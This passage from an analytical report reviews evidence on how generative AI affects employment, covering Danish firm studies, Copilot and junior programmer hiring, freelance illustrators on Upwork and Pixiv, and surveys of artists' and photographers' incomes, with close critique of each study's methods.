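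That calculation assumes that AI did not affect hiring at the other workplaces. If a firm stops recruiting because its managers expect AI to do the work next year, it counts as a non-adopter, and its hiring freeze makes the adopters look better by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard list such freezes as one possible cause of the decline in young workers' jobs. They argue that spillovers to non-adopters have been small overall, since the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark. That share is good evidence about total work, but it would hardly change if firms hired a few thousand fewer beginners.

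Their employment records end in December 2024, so the results come from a period before AI agents were in wide use.

### Small firms that adopted AI in 2023

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, followed firms for a year longer and did find an effect. It identified the firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and tracked their staff month by month until late 2025. Denmark is the only EU country that can identify this group, because it kept asking firms about AI after the EU's statistics office dropped the questions in 2022. A later group would be less useful because the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, and the economists consider the remaining non-users too unusual to serve as a comparison. In September 2026, Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI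 og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) put the share at 59 percent.

Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm had moved from it. Compared with non-users in the same industry, firms that adopted AI were about 6 percent below trend after two years and about 11 percent below by late 2025.

The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one). Employment at these firms was about 15 percent below trend by late 2025, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The adopters hired fewer people but did not lose more people than before, and the number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. The decline was steepest among young university graduates. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 25 percent below trend at the adopters,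 compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages did not respond.

The difference between exposed and other occupations is the best reason to think AI was involved, because a firm that ran short of customers would have less reason to cut hiring mainly in jobs that AI can do. But the size of the decline is hard to explain by the time AI saves. If AI saves 3 percent of working time, a firm that sells no more than before can do the same work with about 3 percent fewer people. Small firms that adopted AI in 2023 may use it much more intensively than the average worker in the chatbot survey, or their owners may have stopped hiring because they expected larger savings. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which suggests that their savings were not large.

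The result also depends on extending two years of growth at the same rate for three more years. Suppose a firm grew by 10 percent a year in 2021 and 2022, when many businesses were recovering from the pandemic, and by 6 percent a year after that. By the end of 2025 it would be about 10 percent below its path, even though it had kept growing and AI had played no part. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes the effect of a slowdown across a whole industry, but not of one that mainly affects fast-growing firms, which may also be the first to try AI. Both groups stayed close to their paths before 2023, but partly because the economists fitted the paths to those years.

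Slides for a June 2026 conference, an earlier version of the work, gave a somewhat different figure. In them, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026, *Prompting Change*) reported a gap of about 8 percent after two years, and about 14 percent when they reweighted the non-users to resemble the adopters more closely. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its exact size.

None of this is yet visible in Danish employment as a whole. If small early adopters held 5 percent of a country's jobs, a 15 percent shortfall at those firms would come to less than 1 percent of employment, even if everyone they would otherwise have hired found no other work. Industries more exposed to AI did lose employment, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption, and the rest to these industries having more firms that were shrinking anyway. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire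 fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said the figures suggested that workers who might have joined the adopters had found jobs elsewhere. According to Myllerup's *Nationalbanken* (2026), in the business newspaper Børsen, Krogstrup saw the change as a sign that firms were adapting to AI, but would not call it a sign that AI had begun to take jobs.

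### Why the two Danish studies differ

The two studies define an AI user differently and stop at different dates.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a user | Workplaces whose staff said in late 2024 that the employer encouraged chatbots | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Compared with | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots | Firms that reported no AI use |
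| Last data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment at the users | No detectable difference, and at most 2% | 6% below their own path after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

Neither study found any change in wages, but a firm can stop recruiting without changing the pay of anyone it already employs. The worker survey covered only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it left out graduates who had applied to the same employers without success.

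The findings on employment conflict more. The extra year explains why the gap grew from 6 to 11 percent, but the gap had already reached 6 percent by about the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect. They also looked directly at hiring by workplaces, so the distinction between employees and people never hired doesn't resolve the conflict.

The study's comparison group probably explains some of the difference. Many people in workplaces that did not encourage chatbots used them anyway, so the study compares heavier users with lighter ones. It also fully counts employers that began encouraging chatbots in the autumn of 2024 as encouraging their use, although they had hardly had time to change their hiring. Firm size probably matters too. The workplace estimates are based on surveyed workers, so employers with many respondents have more influence, and the central bank also found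 no overall decline among large employers. Its economists weighted firms to represent the Danish business population, which has far more small firms than large ones.

These reasons make it plausible that both results are right, but nobody has yet tested this. The wage register already covers 2025, so Humlum and Vestergaard could extend their comparison by a year and split it by firm size. If small workplaces that encourage chatbots still showed no decline in hiring, the central bank's result would look more like a slowdown among fast-growing firms than an effect of AI.

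### Firms that adopted when a contract came up

Neither Danish study fully accounts for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI?* that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt it. The central bank's economists do not claim to have found a causal effect, since a firm's use of AI and its staffing probably follow from the same strategy. For example, an owner who has decided to keep the firm small may buy AI tools and stop hiring as part of the same plan.

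Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided much of this problem for programmers. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that stored their code with GitHub and together employ 38 percent of US programmers. GitHub began selling its coding assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. Large firms rarely buy software outside their regular contract reviews, because a purchase needs approval from legal, security and finance staff. Each firm's review dates were fixed before Copilot existed, so whether a firm came up for review early or late had little to do with its hiring plans.

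A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. This difference makes it possible to estimate the effect of Copilot itself. For example, if hiring at the reviewed firms were 6 percent lower on average, and reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole decline would come from the 20 in every 100 firms that adopted because of the review. Those firms would have cut hiring by about 30 percent. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowered quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 percent, so a firm that would have hired 55 people hired about 39. The decline was concentrated among junior staff in jobs that consist mostly of coding, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but chose people with more experience and more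 advanced degrees.

Adoption did not raise separations, and total technical employment did not change during the first year. The average firm had 8,000 employees, so a drop of 16 hires a quarter is easy to miss in the head count. This fits the central bank's finding that large Danish adopters kept their total staff on trend while moving away from exposed occupations.

The test assumes that reviews have no other effect on hiring. Raymond and Dillon checked this and found that reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, or on the hiring of accountants and similar staff afterwards. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does not obviously help to sell it. The data end in June 2025 and cover only a coding assistant, so they may understate the effect of today's agents.

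Their records also help explain why studies of adopters disagree. Firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more people than other firms before it existed, so a simple comparison makes AI's effect on hiring look better than it is. Hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon conclude that at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 came from conditions that affected the whole occupation, whose effects a comparison by exposure could mistake for those of AI.

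Not every study that tries to correct for firms' choices finds a loss of work. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, used data on more than 12,000 European and American firms and estimated each European firm's likely adoption from that of similar American firms. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. This method works only if whatever leads similar American firms to adopt AI has no separate effect on European firms' employment, an assumption that is harder to defend than relying on the timing of a contract review. The study also measures total staff, a measure on which even Raymond and Dillon found no change in the first year.

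### Juniors and seniors in 41 countries

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, looked for the same pattern in 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They divide AI's effect on a firm's demand for workers into a productivity effect, which is the same for everyone in the firm, and a change in task content (displacement less reinstatement), which differs by type of worker. In its simplest form,

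change in demand for a type of worker = firm-wide productivity effect + change in that type's task content

The study infers that a company has adopted AI when it advertises jobs that involve using generative AI. It then compares the company's foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of companies that had not adopted AI. It uses foreign affiliates because a decision made at headquarters is less likely to be a response to business conditions in the affiliate's country.

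At adopting companies, senior employment rose by 6.7 percent and junior employment fell by 3 percent between January 2021 and March 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The junior share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points. In the simple equation, the productivity effect is the same for both groups, so the difference of nearly 10 points in their employment growth must come from task content. These two figures can't determine whether AI raised demand for everyone by 2 percent or by 6 percent, so the estimate depends on the model. Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe their evidence of productivity gains as suggestive and the gains as modest.

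Most of the fall in the junior share came from growth in senior jobs rather than a loss of junior ones. Senior employment shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment seems to have shifted away from them. The junior losses were somewhat larger in richer and more digitised economies, which would include Denmark and the United States.

The study probably makes the totals look better than they are, because a company has to advertise jobs to count as an adopter. One that uses AI to avoid hiring may appear among the non-adopters, and the small Danish firms that stopped hiring may be among those the method misses. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that advertisements may not capture the use of general tools such as chatbots, which hardly any firm needs to recruit for. The comparison between juniors and seniors is less affected, because both groups work for the same companies,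 and its result agrees with what Raymond and Dillon found using purchase records.

Employment in computing and mathematical jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points at firms that adopted AI, and it also shifted towards senior staff. Almost all of these jobs are in computing, so the increase mostly reflects demand for experienced software and data staff.

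## Freelance illustrators and designers on online platforms

Employers' records omit freelancers, so economists have looked for displaced illustrators on the websites where many of them find clients. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job with a description, a list of skills and a budget. Freelancers bid for the job, and the client may hire one of them. The site stores the posts, bids and fees, a record of commissioned work that no government survey collects.

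These markets should also react to a new technology sooner than salaried employment does. The economists Hui, Reshef and Zhou point out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that ordinary jobs bundle many tasks and run on contracts that are slow to change. A client who wants one logo can decide not to post the job, while a company can't easily cut only the logo work from a designer's position. The technology also arrived on known dates. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became available to the public between July and September 2022, and ChatGPT followed on 30 November.

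### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 80,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. It uses difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who sell design, image editing and art with those in less affected occupations. It excludes writers from this comparison and studies them separately.

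After OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the designers and artists got 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to the comparison group. Writers and editors had almost identical losses after ChatGPT appeared, with 2 percent fewer jobs and 5.2 percent lower earnings. The public could not use the image generators until July, so counting from April probably understates the effect on designers.

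The percentages are rough because they depend on the unit of measurement. In about three-quarters of the monthly records, the freelancer started no new job, and a percentage change from zero has no meaning. Hui and colleagues therefore used a formula that works like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts zeros. If they had counted earnings in cents instead of dollars, the estimated fall would have been more than twice as large. A simpler measure is the chance that a designer or artist starts at least one job in a given month, which fell by 1.4 percentage points from an average of about 24 percent, a drop of about 6 percent.

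Hui and colleagues looked at six signs of quality, including past earnings, clients' success ratings and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and none significantly reduced freelancers' losses. Designers and artists with higher past earnings or better success ratings lost significantly more than others. The badge made no clear difference for designers and artists, but writers with the badge lost more than writers without it. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may gain more from using AI themselves, or that the best ones kept their prices high while a cheap substitute appeared.

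The evidence that top freelancers were not protected is stronger than the evidence that they fared worse than others. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the effects on high-quality workers are not always statistically significant. Still, Hui and colleagues found that designers and artists whose past clients had asked for expert-level work lost more jobs than those whose clients had asked for beginners. This counts against a common view, which the Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany puts forward in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026), that freelancers with standard skills lose work while those with complex expertise adapt.

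Hui and colleagues could observe only freelancers whose accounts were still active in April 2023. Designers who had already quit and closed their accounts are missing from the data, so the true losses were probably larger.

### Job posts by type of work

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted the jobs that clients advertised rather than the work that freelancers got, using about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large unnamed platform. Their comparison group was data entry, video services and audio services, which they call manual-intensive work. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to this group. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17 percent in the year after the image generators arrived.

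Demirci and colleagues' 2024 working paper reports that writing posts fell about 30 percent and posts for software, app and web development fell about 21 percent, so posts for freelance programmers fell nearly as much as those for the writing and coding group as a whole. Image posts had already fallen about 13 percent by the end of November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot be the main cause.

The paper's averages also show where the 17 percent comes from. Demirci and colleagues took the logarithm of weekly posts in each of 61 countries and averaged it for each type of work.

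| Type of work | Change in the average logarithm | Share of posts before | Share of posts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | −0.36 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| 3D modelling | −0.32 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Data entry | −0.25 | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Video services | −0.14 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Audio services | −0.07 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The average fall in the logarithm was 0.34 for the two image categories and 0.15 for the three manual ones. The difference of 0.19 is equivalent to a 17 percent fall relative to the manual categories.

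This method gives audio services as much weight as data entry, although audio services have about a tenth as many posts, and gives a small country as much weight as a large one. Compared with data entry alone, graphic design fell by only about 10 percent. Across the whole platform, image work rose from 27.6 to 30.2 percent of all posts and manual work rose from 12.2 to 13.5 percent, so the ratio between them barely changed. Both shares could rise because writing and coding shrank. Demirci and colleagues report that their result holds with other comparison groups and when they add the countries together. Still, the 17 percent is better read as the fall in a typical country's market than as the share of the platform's image work that disappeared.

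The comparison group could bias the estimate in either direction. AI can also do data entry, which would hide some of the loss in image work. Posts for video and audio services fell much less than posts for data entry. That difference may have causes unrelated to AI, in which case it would exaggerate the loss.

The two studies' figures, 2 percent and 17 percent, measure different things. Demirci and colleagues counted job posts, and clients on the platform they studied hired someone for as few as a quarter of their posts. When freelancers leave, the remaining work is also shared among fewer people. Suppose 100 designers share 100 jobs a month. If the number of jobs falls to 83 and 15 designers leave, the other 85 have about 0.98 jobs each, a fall of only 2 percent. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a study of active accounts could not detect it.

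The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that job posts for work ChatGPT can largely do fell by about 24 percent relative to other work, close to Demirci and colleagues' figure for writing and coding. Both estimates for image work come from the first year or so of image generators, when the tools were much less capable than they are now.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

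Designers and data-entry workers have little in common, so many things besides AI could change demand for one and not the other. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv, a website where people post drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation. It compares their output before and after the launch of a prominent image generator, focusing on the majority of established artists who did not adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators posted significantly fewer works after the launch, while comic artists were less affected.

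Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a comic needs the same characters in the same style from panel to panel. An image generator could produce a good single picture, but it was poor at repeating a character across twenty pictures.

Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv use the same site, draw in similar styles and have much the same audience. If people had lost interest in this kind of art, moved to a rival site or gone back to the office after the pandemic, both groups' posting should have fallen by similar amounts. Illustrators' posting fell much more, so the cause must affect single pictures more than sequences of pictures, as image generators do. The Pixiv result is therefore the most convincing evidence so far that AI itself reduced artists' activity.

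Kim and colleagues found two further patterns that fit this explanation. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save works they like, so the artists were losing attention, not just producing less. Posting also fell more among illustrators who drew characters from franchises, such as Pokémon, that AI users had flooded with images. The second pattern is slightly weaker evidence, because AI users may pick franchises at the height of their popularity, when human artists are about to move on anyway. Illustrators more exposed to AI avoided tags common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of franchises, as one would expect if they were trying to escape the competition.

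None of this measures income. Posting on Pixiv is not itself paid work, though losing viewers can hurt artists who rely on the site to find customers. Some illustrators may have stopped posting to keep their pictures out of AI training data, which would be an effect of AI but not displacement. Avoiding AI training could not easily explain the lost bookmarks, however. The comic artists' advantage may be temporary, since it will shrink as generators get better at keeping a character consistent.

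### Upwork in 2026

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, contains the most recent platform figures. The table compares visual work's share of all Upwork posts in the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Type of work | 2025 | 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | down 11% |
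| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | down 1% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | down 12% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | up 16% |

These figures are shares of Upwork's job posts, so they don't measure the number of jobs. Because Upwork's total shrank between early 2023 and early 2025, the number of illustration posts fell by more than 11 percent. Illustration is a small category on the site, so a modest number of posts can move its share. Chin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change.

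Graphic design has roughly kept its place, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients no longer need designers. Video's share has grown even though AI can now generate video, and some of the growth is in jobs that use AI, such as combining generated clips with editing and motion graphics. An illustrator who can animate is probably in a better position than one who sells only still images.

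Chin and colleagues also sampled ChatGPT conversations and found that art and illustration made up 5.9 percent of them, more than five times their share of Upwork posts. People are clearly making many pictures without an illustrator. Most are probably pictures that nobody would have paid for, such as a birthday card or a portrait of the family dog, so their number is a poor measure of lost commissions.

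### What happens to the price

The number of job posts can hold steady while fees fall. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 about how AI had affected their work. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used generative AI and 7 said it was replacing freelance work.

One graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes. Another freelancer said his community used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now selling them for one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. He had left design for academic writing, which AI threatens at least as much.

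Some clients now use AI to bargain down freelancers' pay. A woman who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing said that when she asks clients why they are offering less, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." A client's belief that AI could do the work can lower a freelancer's income even if the client is wrong or has never tried it.

Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the time saved leads to lower prices. The task model from the first section predicts this when demand is inelastic. If a logo takes a quarter of the time and sells for a quarter of the price, a designer has to sell four times as many to earn the same, but small businesses do not need four times as many logos. The interviews can't show how common this is. Only three of the 30 participants described price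 pressure directly, 25 were students, and Hasan recruited through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews for a study still in progress. Freelancers report that clients produce a first version with AI and then hire someone to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Clients may see this as a smaller job, but finding the faults in a polished draft can take as much skill as making one.

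Platform data seem to show higher budgets for some work. Demirci and colleagues found that budgets for writing and coding posts rose about 6 percent relative to manual work, among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release. In Chin and colleagues' data, fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for projects involving AI than for similar projects without it, but the AI projects were also larger. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours on AI projects, at a posted rate only 1.5 percent higher.

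The average price can also rise because low-priced jobs have disappeared. Suppose clients post five logos at $20 each and one brand design at $200, an average of $50. If three of the logo jobs disappear, the average rises to $80, even though total spending falls from $300 to $240 and the beginners who would have drawn those logos lose the work.

### Who and what the records leave out

Platform freelancers are a small and unusual part of the art market. In Hui and colleagues' image sample, which also includes the comparison occupations, the average freelancer earned about $230 a month on Upwork, and 14 percent lived in the United States. The data leave out illustrators who work for the same publishers every year or sell prints at fairs. Their incomes have to be studied through national statistics and surveys of artists' associations.

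Job posts may also have fallen because clients hired designers elsewhere. If a café owner stops posting on Upwork and pays a designer she met through a friend to make her menu, the platform's records look the same as if she had made it herself with an image generator. Hui and colleagues cite research from 2017 which found that few freelancers work on several platforms and that hiring online does not readily replace hiring offline. Those findings make a large shift to other channels less likely, but they date from well before image generators gave clients a reason to reconsider how they buy images.

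The hardest problem is that many sellers now use AI themselves. Platforms record the fee but not how the freelancer made the picture. Hui and colleagues had no data on who used AI, and Kim and colleagues deliberately focused on artists who had not made it their main tool. A designer who finishes four jobs in the time of one may keep her income by taking work from three others, but an average across all four would show only that the group earns less. Chin and colleagues cite research on Upwork which found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, though specialised skills made the move harder. Studies that follow people within only one occupation, such as Hui and colleagues', cannot show whether those who moved ended up better or worse off.

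## Artists' incomes in national statistics and professional surveys

The main evidence on artists outside the freelance platforms comes from government statistics and surveys by artists' professional bodies, which appear to contradict each other. US government data up to 2024 show no clear fall in artists' earnings, yet nearly half of the illustrators who answered a British survey in 2026 said they had lost work to AI.

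### US earnings and hours up to 2024

The main study of the government data, by the economist Christos Makridis, appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. The working-paper version, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), compares artistic occupations with one another using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and art directors about 0.50. Actors score about 0.18 and dancers 0.04, according to *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis's summary for the polling company Gallup.

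He then used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences, to estimate how the gap between more and less exposed occupations changed from 2017 to 2024.

No clear earnings gap opened between occupations more and less exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared. In the employer wage statistics, which cover salaried jobs, pay did slightly better in the more exposed occupations, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employment, however, grew more slowly in some highly exposed occupations in 2023, though Makridis found this only in some versions of the calculation.

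The Census Bureau's American Community Survey also covers the self-employed, which makes it the better source on artists. Using its data, Makridis found that earnings in the occupations more exposed to AI rose modestly in 2023 and lost some of that gain in 2024. Working hours rose more clearly, starting in 2022, and stayed high through 2024.

Longer hours on much the same earnings mean lower pay per hour. If an animator earns 1 percent more in a year but works 4 percent longer, her hourly pay has dropped by about 3 percent. Makridis interprets the pattern as a sign that artists are reorganising their work around AI. That may be right, but the image generators and ChatGPT reached the public only in the second half of 2022, so they can't account for much of the first year's rise. Some of it may instead reflect the recovery of live music from the pandemic, which was still under way in 2022,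 since composers and disc jockeys are among the most exposed artists.

Makridis also used Gallup's workforce panel, in which about one in four artists say they use AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall. Artists are more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas and automate small tasks. He concludes that AI has so far shifted artists' tasks more than it has displaced artists.

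The study found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate loss because it had so few artistic occupations to compare. Makridis notes in *Post-ChatGPT*, an article from his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, that the standard errors were high and that the data cover only the early days of generative AI. The study is still good evidence that the average earnings of working artists had not collapsed by 2024.

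### What British illustrators report

The Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 British illustrators in 2026. According to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), 46 percent had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year, and 22 percent of that group had lost more than half of it.

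| What clients did | Share of illustrators |
|---|---|
| Sent AI images in a brief or reference board | 62% |
| Asked the illustrator to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Pressed for a lower fee | 31% |
| Asked for faster delivery | 27% |

The illustrators affected in these ways still have the commission, so a count of lost jobs would miss them. Comic artists have also lost work to AI and been hired by clients to redraw or refine its pictures, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), a report on the survey for a Brazilian comics site. Comic artists on Pixiv had been protected because image generators could not keep a character consistent, but that protection seems to be weakening.

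The 46 percent is a share of the people who chose to answer the survey. The Association of Illustrators' invitation to take part, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was open to non-members and circulated through professional networks. It began by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of artists' work, and said the association wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. Earlier that year, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the association had joined four other creators' bodies in demanding government action on AI.

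Illustrators who have lost commissions have more reason to answer such an invitation than those who have had a good year. If illustrators who had lost work were three times as likely to reply as the rest, a true share of 22 percent would produce a survey result of 46 percent. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the survey can't establish how many British illustrators have lost work to AI.

The rise from 32 to 46 percent is harder to dismiss, because much of this bias would have been present in both years. With 549 replies, chance alone could move the result by about 4 points either way, far less than the 14-point rise. A change in who replied could matter more. In 2026, 60 percent of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. These rates imply that about 42 percent of respondents belonged to such a group, so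 the overall figure depends heavily on their share. But even if none of the 2025 respondents had belonged to one, the 2026 rate among the others would still be higher than the 32 percent reported in 2025.

The sample sizes are another reason for caution. The association also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32 percent comes from that survey, the 2026 sample is about a tenth as large, and the illustrators who answered again may have been those with the most to complain about. The increase is probably real but may well be smaller than 14 points.

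The association also asked illustrators how much money they had lost. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the sum, just over half put the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that UK visual artists who work mainly as artists had a median income from self-employment of £12,500 a year. A loss of £2,500 is a fifth of that income.

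CREATe also found that this median fell by 47.5 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image generators had been publicly available for only about a year by the end of that period, so they can't have caused most of the decline. If the median kept falling at the same rate, nearly 5 percent a year, many illustrators would report lower incomes in 2026 even if no client had ever used AI. In its own report, the Association of Illustrators warns against blaming AI for everything and names the weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets as other causes.

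The survey's best evidence of displacement comes from the question about clients who chose AI, which is more specific than the question about income. Some clients tell the illustrator they will use AI instead, but others stop calling without explanation, so some of the answers are guesses.

### The photographers' £34,900

The Association of Photographers, another British professional body, surveyed its members in January 2025 and January 2026. Both times, 58 percent of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, but the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*.

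About 600 of the association's 3,000 members answered the 2026 survey, and about 350 of them reported losing work to AI. The share of all members who lost work to AI could therefore be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the other 2,400 did, to 92 percent, if all of them did. The survey alone can't narrow that range.

The average loss of £34,900 is even less reliable, because it may come from only 29 photographers who put a figure on their losses. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives the total loss as £1,012 million but converts it to $1.4 million, which makes sense only if the total was about £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives almost exactly 29. In a group that small, a few large studios can change the average substantially. If 24 of the 29 had lost £14,400 each, as in the previous year, five losses of about £133,000 would raise the average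 to £34,900.

PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives a much larger total of £104.7 million, which is the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by all 3,000 members. This assigns the average loss to members who reported no loss and to the four in five who never replied.

The same photographers reported that their income had risen by 10 percent over the year. A photographer whose income rose from £40,000 to £44,000 and who also reported losing £34,900 to AI would be claiming that she could otherwise have earned £78,900, nearly twice the previous year's income. Few businesses grow that fast, so probably either different photographers had the gains and the losses, or some respondents valued lost work at prices that clients would no longer have paid anyway.

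PetaPixel also reports that the number of commissioned images members licensed fell by 65 percent. Income can rise while that number falls if low-paid, high-volume jobs disappear and better-paid ones remain, as seems to have happened with some work on freelance platforms. Photographers who left the profession are also likely to have let their membership lapse, so the income figure would mostly cover those who were doing well enough to stay.

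The Association of Photographers, like the illustrators' body, campaigns on AI. In *Brave New World?*, its statement for the launch of the joint report in January 2026, its chief executive, Isabelle Doran, described generative AI as "severely crushing" photographers' livelihoods. The average loss more than doubled, which supports her description, but the association deserves some credit for also publishing a 10 percent rise in income, which does not support it.

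### Artists whose profession researchers checked

For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Because anyone can claim to be an artist in an online survey, they asked people for evidence, such as a portfolio, before sending them a personal link. They required no further proof from the 35 artists recruited through a professional convention or trusted contacts. About three-quarters of the 378 made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

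| How AI had affected them | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to their job or business | 61% |
| Less power to negotiate individually | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

Forty-three percent were neutral on income. Far more artists thought AI had taken opportunities from them than thought it had already lowered their income. Some may have replaced the lost work, and some may be judging the market by what they hear from colleagues.

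The written answers suggest that the effect depends on the client. An illustrator reported that publishers firmly prohibit AI while advertisers increasingly use it. Most artists whose clients or bosses discouraged AI were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, while those under pressure to use it tended to have formal jobs. One former art director wrote that their employer had fired them. An illustrator and printmaker said that AI images had brought in more customers, because people cared about handmade work more than one might think.

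Jiang and colleagues checked that the respondents were artists, but they could not check whether AI had caused the losses. They recruited nearly all of the artists through online communities, starting from the social network of the first author, a professional illustrator with a stake in the debate. Potential respondents knew that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, which the researchers accept probably attracted people with strong and negative views. Of those who responded, 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it in their work.

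### Creative-industry jobs since 2022

Payroll statistics are more recent than the earnings data and look much worse. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, an article in his economics newsletter Apricitas, Politano (2026) calculates that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. The only comparable declines in modern US media employment came with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and the country is not in recession now.

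Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the industry's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. The remaining losses, roughly 30,000, came from everything else, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. Illustrators and designers therefore account for a small part of these losses, and many of the people counted are not artists. An industry count includes a film studio's accountants and drivers but leaves out a designer who works for a bank.

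Politano names several causes besides AI. Hollywood companies have merged, studios have moved production abroad, and audiences have shifted from traditional media to creators on social media. Newspapers and magazines have been shedding jobs for decades. He also thinks AI's contribution is hard to measure because media firms keep quiet about using it, partly to avoid a public backlash and because admitting to it could weaken their copyrights.

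His main argument that AI plays a role is that every branch of digital art and media is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. This is a rough difference-in-differences with live entertainment as the comparison group, but some of the other causes affect only one group. Social media takes viewers from television but not from concerts, and a film shot in Hungary takes no work from an American theatre. Live entertainment was also still recovering from the pandemic at the start of the period. Any of these would produce the same pattern without AI.

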